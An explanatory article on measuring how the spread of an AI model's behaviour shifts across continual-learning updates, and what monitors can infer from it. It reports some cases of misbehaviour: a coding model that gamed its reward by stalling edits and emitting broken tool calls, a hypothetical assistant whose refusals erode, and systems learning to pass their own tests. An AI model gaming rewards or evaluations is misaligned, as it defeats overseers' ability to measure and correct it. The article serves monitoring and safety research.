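# How the Spread of a Model's Behaviour Changes During Continual Learning, and What Monitors Can Infer From It

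## Continual learning and the spread of a model's behaviour

Continual learning is the repeated updating of an AI model, or of a memory attached to it, from new experience, with each update starting from the state the last one left. Examples include a language model that a company retrains every week on its users' corrections and an assistant that keeps notes about its users and reads them before answering. Developers mostly track the effects of updates through averages, such as the share of exam questions the model gets right or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. An average can stay the same while the individual answers change considerably. Averages leave out the spread of a model's behaviour, which is how much its answers differ between requests and between repeated attempts at the same request.

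Suppose a pharmacy chain tests the assistant on its website with a probe set, a fixed list of questions that testers put to every version of the model. The list has 100 questions, 20 of which the assistant should refuse, such as how to forge a prescription. In January it refuses exactly those 20. By June, after many updates, it still refuses 20 questions, so the refusal rate on the chain's dashboard has not changed. But ten of those refusals are now to ordinary questions about cold remedies, and the assistant answers ten of the questions it should refuse, so it is both less safe and less useful than it was in January.

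The variance over questions (between-input spread) would miss this swap too, because on both dates the assistant always refuses 20 questions and always answers 80. Detecting the swap requires comparing the two versions on each question (the paired change). The average could also stay the same if the assistant began refusing 40 of the questions on about half of all attempts and answering the rest. Variation would then shift from between questions to between attempts at the same question (within-input spread). At the extreme, each question would have a one-in-five chance of being refused, and a refusal would give no information about what the customer had asked.

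The question is what causes these shifts in the spread of a model's behaviour during continual learning, and how well monitoring them could predict gains or losses in the model's capabilities or safety.

### What an update does

A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on fewer, more specific examples, adjusting the weights in small updates to make the desired answers more probable. A checkpoint is the saved state of the model after a given update.

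Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, training learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA instead of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in full fine-tuning. A small adapter can still have large effects on behaviour, because the model uses W + BA on every input.

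In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of copying ones the developer supplies. Each answer gets a reward score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise can therefore become more common.

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. Researchers have long treated it as a problem of lost skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) extends the concern to safety, because a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and nothing protects it from later updates.

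### Levels of continual learning

Some forms of continual learning leave a model's weights unchanged. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what adapts. A frozen system adapts nothing, so it behaves the same way toward a given input for every user and on every day. In-context learning, the first level, accumulates information during a conversation and loses it when the conversation ends. Storage-based learning, the second level, adds an external store, such as a memory file or a searchable collection of documents, that the system can write to and read from in later sessions. Parameter-based learning, the third level, changes the system's own parameters after release, usually the model's weights. One system can combine several levels. The second and third can run centrally for all users or separately for each user,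 in which case copies of the same released model come to behave differently.

Pacchiardi and colleagues write z(s,t) for the internal state of a system after turn t of session s. This state may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x. In all other systems, the distribution for the same input can change over time. Even a frozen model may give varying answers to one question because it samples them at random, so the sign of learning is a change in the distribution between two dates, rather than variation over repeated attempts alone.

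Their definition excludes new versions that a provider releases and fine-tuning that a user starts once, because neither adapts continuously and by itself. This boundary is not always clear. A company that retrains its model on user feedback several times a day decides each time whether to release the result. But each update starts from the last state and can shift the model's answers, so studies of spread should treat such a system as a continual learner.

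### What is in use

Language models learn in context in every ordinary chat. Learning through storage has also become common. Hornstein notes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback.

Changing a model's weights after release is still mostly confined to research. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, the most capable ones. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) likewise reports that the reasoning models businesses use do not learn continuously from what those businesses know. The start-up it profiles works around this by refining the prompts without changing the models.

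The best-documented exception is Cursor's coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor on 26 March 2026) describes how the company retrains the model on its users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours. By Cursor's own figures, which are averages, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% in a live comparison on an earlier version, Composer 1.5.

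Other firms sell similar services. Trajectory, a start-up, retrains openly available models on feedback from its customers' users. Its customers include the legal AI firm Harvey and the finance firm Rogo, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. When *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* described Trajectory's models in May 2026, they changed only once a week, so critics could doubt that they counted as continual learning at all. Updates must pass the customer's own tests and get its approval before they reach users, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. Noeri, which launched publicly with $110 million in funding, also promises to send every change, including parameter changes, to a person for approval.

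Deployed systems that update their weights do so in steps, with a check before each release. These steps leave a series of checkpoints that researchers can compare to study how the spread of a model's behaviour changes.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more radical experiment, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, without a training step. Of eight reported sessions under the main protocol, three ended in an edit, and the best one raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody had independently replicated the result by late November, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session also began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and the method is not yet continual learning by the definition above.

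### Capability and propensity

Learning can change both a model's capabilities and its propensities. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as planning many steps ahead or assisting with a chemical synthesis. Propensities are what it tends to do under given conditions, including its patterns of refusal, its honesty and its conversational style. The pharmacy's assistant may be as able to answer questions about cold remedies in June as it was in January, even if its propensities have changed.

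Cursor based part of the reward for its coding model, Composer, on the edits it made to users' code, and the model could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues report that during training the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. Nothing suggests that the model had lost the ability to edit, but it had become less likely to do so. In another episode, Cursor had been discarding every training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, and the model began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An average over all tasks can hide a change like this, which affects only some inputs, though the post does not say what happened to the average.

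Pacchiardi and colleagues list further ways learning can go wrong. Safety behaviour can erode, one domain can grow at the expense of the rest, and a change to one propensity can spill over into another. They cite two examples of spillover. Rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made one model more inclined to mention goblins, and in "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely. Both examples come from deliberate training by developers or researchers, not from models that learned on the job. Pacchiardi and colleagues infer that gradual, cumulative learning would plausibly leave more room for such failures.

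A model that stops answering questions about drug doses may have forgotten the doses or become more reluctant to give them. A tester cannot tell which from the behaviour score alone, which is the number given to one answer (for example, 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal). The tester needs further probes, such as asking the same question in a setting where the model has no reason to refuse.

### Why a test at release assumes a fixed model

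In the usual form of safety testing, an evaluator tests a model and reports the results before the developer releases it. The report describes what users will meet only because the released model is the one that was tested. If the model keeps learning after release, users meet a succession of later versions that nobody has examined. Much of the rest of the safety toolkit also depends on the model staying fixed. Developers calibrate the monitors that watch a deployed system on tests from before release, so a monitor may raise false alarms about inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss failures that did not exist when it was calibrated. According to the abstract of the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many alignment techniques also presuppose a single static base model.

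The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant. Users sometimes object when it refuses, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving way after an objection usually satisfies the user, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. One might add that objections would cluster where refusals annoy people, such as in security work, and the loss of caution would probably cluster there too.

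One remedy is to test the model again after each update, as Cursor does by running its test suite on every new checkpoint. This works for one central model that changes a few times a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for systems that adapt separately to each user. They propose instead to study in advance how a system's behaviour can develop and to forecast how it will change. Repeated testing is also risky because a system that learns from all its interactions may learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

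How useful a release test remains depends on the design of the continual learning system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can move a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. It also distinguishes updates that people can read from those they cannot. If a system stores what it learns as text, its developer can inspect the file and remove it when behaviour drifts too far. A single lesson is harder to remove from weights, although a developer who has kept the earlier checkpoint can restore it and undo all the later updates.

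These claims rest more on argument than on measurement. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks for the failures of continual learning cover narrow domains and are isolated from one another. Environments for continual reinforcement learning mostly measure overall performance or transfer between tasks, not how a profile of behaviour develops.

There are few direct studies of how the spread of a language model's behaviour changes over a long series of updates, so most of the evidence is indirect. The closest work fine-tunes a model on several tasks in sequence and tests it after each. Studies of a single fine-tuning run are far more common, and they can show which inputs one update affects, but not whether the changes accumulate or cancel over many updates. Reinforcement learning experiments follow one long run and show how answers narrow or lose their connection to the question.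 Research on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, bears on whether uncertainty shifts before performance does. Safety evaluations that sort requests by kind can expose a swap like the pharmacy's. The idea that growing fluctuations might signal a sudden change comes from the theory of tipping points in systems such as lakes and climates, and is applied to repeatedly trained models only by analogy.

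## How to split the spread into parts and compare two versions

To track how the spread of a model's behaviour changes between updates, a tester runs the same probe set on every checkpoint, asks each question several times and gives each answer a behaviour score. The law of total variance splits the variance of each checkpoint's scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into between-input and within-input spread.

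### The law of total variance

Write Y for the score of one answer, m(x) for the model's average score on prompt x, and μ for the average of m(x) over the whole probe set. The distance between one score and the overall average is the sum of two steps:

Y − μ = [m(x) − μ] + [Y − m(x)]

Squaring this gives the square of each step plus twice their product. For a given prompt the first step is a fixed number, and the second averages to zero over repeated attempts, because m(x) is the average of Y on that prompt. The product therefore averages to zero too, which leaves

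Var(Y) = Var[m(x)] + E[Var(Y | x)]

where E stands for the average over prompts. The first term is the between-input spread and the second is the within-input spread. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the law to tests of language models, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both terms across many models and benchmarks.

Suppose a probe set contains 1,000 dangerous requests, and each answer scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. At checkpoint A, the model gives a harmful answer to each request on 10% of attempts. At checkpoint B, it always gives a harmful answer to 100 of the requests and never does for the other 900.

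| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Between-input spread | 0 | 0.09 |
| Within-input spread | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At A, all prompts have the same average score, so the variance between prompts is 0 and the variance within each prompt is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At B, repeated attempts at a prompt always get the same score, so the variance within each prompt is 0 and the variance between prompt averages is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09.

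At checkpoint A, anyone who repeats a request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whichever request they choose. At checkpoint B, repeating a request doesn't change the result, but a person who finds one of the 100 weak prompts gets a harmful answer every time. The developer could find those prompts and train the model on them. This wouldn't work at A, where every request is equally likely to produce a harmful answer, so knowing whether an answer was harmful doesn't help identify the request that produced it (zero mutual information).

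The totals are equal because the total variance of a yes/no score depends only on its mean. A score Y that can only be 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average of Y² is the mean, p, and the total variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). If a dashboard already shows the mean, adding the total variance gives no new information, but adding the split does. For graded scores, such as a harm rating from 1 to 5, the total variance can change while the mean stays the same.

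A and B are extreme cases. Wang found that language models' success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Under that distribution, each component is exactly half of p(1 − p). An even split is therefore a rough guide to what is ordinary, but all of the data came from tests scored for correctness, and refusals may behave differently.

### Shares and absolute amounts

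Researchers often report the between-input spread as a share of the total, called the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is 0 at A and 1 at B. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC of two OpenAI models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. They asked each model every question 64 times. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time, with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 with web search was right 44.2% of the time, with an ICC of 0.629.

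An ICC can rise while answers to the same question become more variable. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable, but their ICCs and between-question variances (0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5) imply that the within-input variance more than doubled, from about 0.044 to about 0.094. GPT-4o failed nearly every time, so its answers had little variance of either kind. A comparison between checkpoints with different means therefore needs both components in absolute terms.

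By contrast, on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o when both could search (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). Both comparisons are between separately released models, not successive states of one model, so they give no evidence on how an update affects the split.

The split also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses its most probable token. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the between-input spread is 1/12 and the within-input spread is 1/6. At zero, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below, so the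 between-input spread triples to 1/4 and the within-input spread disappears. Wang observed a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the variation came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from differences between attempts at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Testing the 1,000 requests at temperature zero could be seriously misleading. If each answer is a single choice between complying and refusing, checkpoint A would refuse every request, because refusal is the likelier choice on each prompt. Its measured harmful rate would be 0%, while checkpoint B's would be its true 10%. The tester would report a sudden loss of safety between A and B, although users, who get sampled answers, would on average see no change. Checkpoints therefore need testing at the temperature people use.

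### Rewording the same question

People ask the same thing in different words, with different typos, and a model may answer one version and refuse another. If each wording counts as an input of its own, this variation is part of the between-input spread. Applying the law of total variance a second time separates it out:

total = spread between questions + spread between wordings of a question + spread between attempts at one wording

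Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the example are 100 questions in ten wordings each. If the 100 prompts that always succeed at B are ten questions in all their wordings, the whole 0.09 lies between questions. If they are instead one wording of every question, each question has the same average, 0.1, and the whole 0.09 lies between wordings of the same question. A user who tried enough wordings could then succeed on any question.

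In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question's wording affects whether models answer it correctly. They altered questions from widely used benchmarks without changing the right answer, by paraphrasing them or by adding typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, emotional phrases or personas. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest alterations and found that five had removed something essential from the question. Variation between versions of the same question made up about half of the total variance for most of the openly available models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

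These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so they could not tell whether a typo changed the model's answer or the answer would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Their derivation includes a third term for repeated attempts, which they assume is negligible when the model picks its most probable answer. That assumption is weaker for commercial models, whose answers can vary even at temperature zero.

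Other studies have found much smaller effects, partly because they divide up a different quantity. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the uncertainty (variance) in the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to wording, and 72.2% to differences between questions within a subject. When wording affects each question differently, much of its effect cancels out in the average, so a model can have a stable average and still be erratic on individual questions. Messing also used only four wordings, all with equivalent format and instructions, whereas *Brittlebench* deliberately included noise.

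The size of the wording effect also depends on what the score measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 attempts at each. The version of the request explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the model gave. Repeated attempts explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. Some versions asked for more than the original, for instance by telling the model to act as a highly creative person, so the 36% is not purely an effect of rewording.

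Safety tests also need a judge to score the answers, and this is often another language model. On 141 answers from the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular answers for another 16.7%. A tester who switches judges between two checkpoints could easily mistake a difference in the judges' strictness for a change in the model. Keeping the same judge avoids this, although even the same judge may score a new style of answer differently.

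Missing scores can also mislead a monitor. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey and compared the noise from random seeds and wording with the differences between models. The noise was larger for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. Nguyen and Ahmad add standard deviations, so their ratio is not a share of variance. One model, Llama 3.1-8B, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every wording, and they recorded its spread on those questions as undefined rather than zero. If a monitor dropped refusals and recorded the spread as zero, a model that had begun to refuse would look perfectly steady.

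All of these studies tested finished models at one point in time. None measured whether the wording component grows or shrinks over a series of model updates.

### Comparing two checkpoints input by input

Splitting the variance at each checkpoint still does not reveal which prompts changed. For that, a tester needs the paired change on each prompt, d(x) = m_new(x) − m_old(x). The new averages are the old ones plus the changes, so the usual rule for the variance of a sum gives

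Var(m_new) = Var(m_old) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(m_old, d)

The new between-input spread is the old spread plus the variance of the paired changes plus twice the covariance of the old scores and the changes. The covariance is positive if prompts that already scored high tend to rise more than the rest, which spreads the scores further apart, and negative if they tend to fall relative to the rest.

Between A and B, 100 prompts rise by 0.9 and 900 fall by 0.1. The changes average zero and have variance 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. All the old scores are equal, so the covariance is zero, and the identity correctly gives a new between-input spread of 0 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.09. If a later update took the model from B back to A, the changes would again have variance 0.09, but the high scores would fall and the low scores would rise. The covariance would therefore be −0.09, and the new between-input spread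 would be 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.

The identity also explains why the between-input spread did not change after the swap in the pharmacy's assistant. With 20 refusals in 100 questions, that spread was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in January. The ten lost refusals and ten new ones are twenty changes of size 1, which have variance 0.20. Their covariance with the January scores is −0.10, because the questions that the assistant stopped refusing all had high scores in January. The identity counts the covariance twice, so the new spread is 0.16 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.16. The swap therefore shows up in the variance of the paired changes but not in the between-input spread.

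A coarser version of this comparison groups the questions by kind. In January the whole 0.16 came from the difference between forbidden and ordinary questions. In June the assistant refused half of the forbidden questions and an eighth of the ordinary ones, so the spread between the two kinds fell to 0.0225 and the remaining 0.1375 was within them. Mixing kinds can also mislead in the other direction, because differences between them can inflate the ICC. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore subtracts each task's average before pooling results from several tasks.

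### Estimating the parts from a few attempts

So far the averages m(x) have been exact. A real tester has only k attempts per prompt, and the observed average on a prompt equals the true one plus sampling noise, whose variance is the within-input variance divided by k. The observed averages therefore differ from each other even when the true ones do not:

expected variance of the observed averages = between-input spread + within-input spread / k

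With five attempts per prompt at checkpoint A, the naive estimate of the between-input spread is 0.09 / 5 = 0.018, although the true value is zero. About 590 prompts would produce no harmful answer in five attempts, 328 would produce one, and 82 would produce two or more. A tester might well conclude that those 82 were the model's weak spots, even though all 1,000 prompts have the same chance of producing a harmful answer.

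To correct the between-input estimate, the tester estimates the within-input variance from the repeated attempts, divides it by the number of attempts per prompt, k, and subtracts the result. For a yes/no score with observed average q on a prompt, the unbiased estimate of the within-input variance is q(1 − q) × k / (k − 1), which the tester then averages over prompts. The corrected between-input estimate will sometimes be slightly below zero when the true value is close to zero. Rounding these negative estimates up to zero would bring back some of the bias. With only one attempt per prompt, the tester can't estimate the within-input variance and so can't split the spread.

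Adding more prompts does not remove this bias, because every prompt contributes the same error. Wang drew five answers per question from two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and compared the results with estimates from 1,000 answers. Without the correction, the estimated between-question variance of the difference between the models was about 70% off even with 2,000 resampled questions. Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. The same bias probably explains this fall, because their formula for the between-question variance does not subtract the sampling noise.

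Paired changes pick up noise from both checkpoints. If a tester ran five attempts per prompt at A and five more at the same checkpoint, the naive variance of the paired changes would be 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.036, even though no update had taken place. The noise also biases the covariance between the old scores and the changes in the negative direction, because a prompt that scored high by chance in the first batch will usually score lower in the second. After any update, the prompts that looked most dangerous will therefore seem to have improved. A tester can avoid this bias by splitting the old checkpoint's attempts in two, using one half to rank the prompts and the other to compute the changes.

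If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the tester can avoid sampling noise by reading the token's probability directly from the model, as Miller recommends. That probability is m(x), and the within-input variance is m(x)[1 − m(x)]. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering.

Repeating prompts also leaves fewer answers for new ones. The variance of the overall average is the between-input spread divided by the number of prompts, n, plus the within-input spread divided by the total number of answers, n × k. If that total is fixed, the second term is constant, so the average is most precise when each prompt is asked only once. To separate the two spreads, a tester must ask at least some prompts more than once and accept a less precise average.

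### Why pairing is more precise

Testers can compare two checkpoints by subtracting their average scores or by averaging the change in score on each prompt. Both methods give the same difference but different estimates of its uncertainty. Treating the two averages as independent gives a variance of [Var(Y_old) + Var(Y_new)] / n with one attempt per prompt. Miller shows that using the prompt-level changes lowers this by 2 Cov(m_old, m_new) / n. If the same prompts are hard for both checkpoints, happening to pick hard prompts affects both averages equally and cancels out of the difference.

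Pairing does not help when comparing A with B, because A's prompt averages are all equal and so cannot correlate with B's. Suppose a small update to B produces checkpoint C, in which ten of the 100 weak prompts have become safe and ten of the 900 safe ones have become weak. B and C then have the same overall average. If we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its sampling error) is √(0.18 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. Pairing the results by prompt gives changes with variance 0.02, so the standard error falls to √(0.02 / 1,000), or 0.45 points, a third as large. Successive checkpoints in continual learning should often resemble B and C, since each starts from the last.

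The gains are similar on real benchmarks. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model scoring about 50% would need to beat a rival by 11 points without pairing for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. Without pairing, the difference between the runs was indistinguishable from noise. Pairing raised it to 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging is convenient for deciding which run is better, but it assumes that the checkpoints behave almost alike. In a study of how behaviour changes between checkpoints, it would blur those changes, so repeated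 attempts at each checkpoint are safer.

These standard errors treat the probe set as a sample from all the requests users might send. If the tester only wants to know whether the model has changed on these prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty and only the noise between attempts remains. Neither calculation includes run-to-run spread. A second model trained on the same data with a different random seed might have changed on other prompts, and the tester would have to repeat the training to find out.

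Most paired tests also check only for a change in the average. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for yes/no scores, compares the number of prompts that changed in one direction with the number that changed in the other. In the pharmacy's case both numbers are ten, so the test detects no change. Repeated-measures analysis of variance can compare a whole series of checkpoints at once, but it too tests averages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that with two models, its result is the square of the ordinary paired test statistic. To detect a swap, the tester has to compare the variance of the paired changes, corrected for noise, with the value produced by two batches of answers from a single checkpoint.

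## Why one update moves some inputs more than others

A model computes all its answers with the same weights, so an update that corrects one answer also changes others. For a small update, calculus gives an approximate formula for how much the model's answer to each prompt changes.

### From a training example to another input

Take a model whose output f(x) on input x is a single number, such as the logit (the log-odds) of refusing request x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much this output would change per unit of change in each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient of each training example x_i, in proportion to the error e_i. If the model should refuse and does so with probability p, the error is 1 − p. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the weights change by

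Δθ = η Σ e_i ∇f(x_i)

To find the effect on another input x, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's influence on f(x) and add up the results:

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ = η Σ K(x, x_i) e_i, where K(x, x_i) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i)

The similarity kernel K is the overlap between two gradients. K is positive if a weight change that raises one output also raises the other, zero if the change doesn't affect the other output, and negative if the change lowers it. Training the pharmacy's assistant to refuse a question about forging a prescription could make it refuse one about renewing a prescription, if the gradients for the two questions have a large overlap. Harmless training examples can weaken refusals in the same way.

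The formula is exact for a linear model, f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features of the input. The gradient is φ(x). If every φ(x) has length one, the overlap of an input with itself is 1. Suppose one training step raises the output on the trained input by 1, and four probes have overlaps of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 with that input. Their outputs change by those amounts. The mean change is 0.25, although one probe rose four times as much and another fell. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, or 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.3125.

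Over a series of updates, these changes add up. Ten updates with the same effect would multiply every change by ten and the variance of the paired changes by a hundred, to 31.25. If the updates' effects were equally large but uncorrelated across the probes, their variances would add, giving 3.125. A stream of similar feedback can therefore widen the spread of a model's behaviour much faster than the same amount of varied feedback.

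Language models produce a score for every possible next token, so the kernel becomes a matrix. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) write the change in log-probabilities for an input x_o after one training step on x_u as −η A K G, plus an error of order η². G is the model's probabilities minus the target, K is the kernel matrix, which measures the overlap, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In their example with handwritten digits, training on a 4 makes the model more likely to answer "4" for other 4s and for 9s that look similar, but hardly affects its answers for dissimilar digits. After many steps, the model gives noticeable probability to "9" when shown a 4.

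In a language model, the overlap depends on the answers as well as the questions. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may cause some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, simplifying it by following only the first token of each answer.

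### The same shift has more effect near 50%

An update can shift the logits for two prompts equally but change the model's behaviour much more on one than on the other. If a model refuses with probability p, a small shift in the logit changes p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the refusal rate changes about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. For example, raising the logit by 0.1 takes a refusal rate of 50% to 52.5%, but a rate of 99% only to about 99.1%.

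The logit of a nearly certain answer can therefore fall steadily while its probability barely changes. If every update lowers the logit by 0.1, a refusal rate of 99% falls only to 93% after 20 updates, but it reaches 50% after 46. A tester who tracks the logit would see the decline from the start, but would need to read the probabilities from the model, because telling 99% from 98.9% takes many sampled answers. Shifts in the logits can also make a confidence threshold that developers set at an earlier checkpoint unreliable, even if the most probable answer stays the same.

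### When the kernel itself changes

The formula is only an approximation for real networks, because the gradients change as the weights do. A tester can recalculate the kernel after each step, but can use one kernel to forecast many updates only if it stays roughly constant. Ren and Sutherland note that the kernel usually changes slowly in fine-tuning with a small learning rate, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it stays relatively stable in the digit example. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) describes as a reasonable hypothesis that inputs influence each other in fine-tuning much as they did in the original training.

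Some theories of continual learning treat the network as linear around its starting weights for the whole sequence of tasks. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) does this on the grounds that the kernel stays constant in infinitely wide networks. But *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that, in practice, the kernel kept improving through most of training, even on a single task.

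Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reactivation*, tested the assumption on image classifiers that learned tasks in sequence. They measured the kernel on images from the first task, before and after the switch to a second. During the first task, the kernel changed less in wider networks, as theory predicts, but at the switch it changed abruptly at every width. Its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly training affects the network's outputs on those images, dropped sharply and then gradually recovered.

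The more unfamiliar classes the second task contained, the more the kernel changed, with the first few having the greatest effect. When only the proportions of familiar classes changed, the kernel moved little and did not change abruptly at the switch. These experiments used image classifiers, so extending the results to language models is a guess. If language models behave similarly, a kernel measured at the last checkpoint would be a better guide when users ask more of the same kinds of questions than when they start asking a new kind.

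A network can also stop learning new tasks from updates. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that when a network failed to learn a new task, most of the meaningful curvature in its loss (the error that training minimises) had already vanished when the task began. This may warn of lost capability, but measuring it requires access to the weights, and it does not show up directly in the spread of answers.

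### Internal drift with stable answers

A model's internal workings can also change without visibly changing its behaviour. Suppose one layer represents concepts as points on a plane. If training rotates every point by 30 degrees and the next layer learns to undo the rotation, the model gives the same answers even though the layer's internal values are different. Neuroscientists call this kind of change representational drift, and they have observed it by tracking neurons in animals whose performance stayed stable for weeks or months.

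Pashakhanloo, in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), traces some of this drift to data the network has learned to ignore. In one simulation, a network with 50 input units and 30 output units learned to represent the 30 directions in which its data varied most and to suppress the other 20. As training continued on the same kind of data, the network still represented those 30 directions, but its representation of each input slowly rotated.

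The cause lies in the update rule. Once the network has learned its task, the weight change from an input is proportional to the product of its relevant and irrelevant parts. An input with only one of these parts causes no change, whereas a mixture of both gives the weights a small push. Training corrects the part of the disturbance that would harm performance, but it has no reason to correct a rotation, so rotations accumulate. For this network, with m outputs, n inputs and a small variance λ in each irrelevant direction, the drift rate is approximately

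D ≈ η³ λ² (m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Drift becomes four times as fast when the variance of the irrelevant data doubles, and twice as fast when the number of irrelevant dimensions (n − m) doubles. Pashakhanloo found that drift also increased with both quantities in three other types of network, although the formulas differ. One of these networks, a two-layer network trained on labelled examples, drifted somewhat even without irrelevant data.

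The formulas describe small networks learning from an unchanging source of data, so they do not give a drift rate for a language model. They do show that a network can change internally without becoming more or less capable. A monitor that reads a model's internal activations could become unreliable after enough updates, even if the model's answers on the probe set had not changed.

### The stability gap

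Answers can also change temporarily. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and tested them after every training step, instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks collapsed just after each switch to a new one and then partly recovered. They named this the stability gap.

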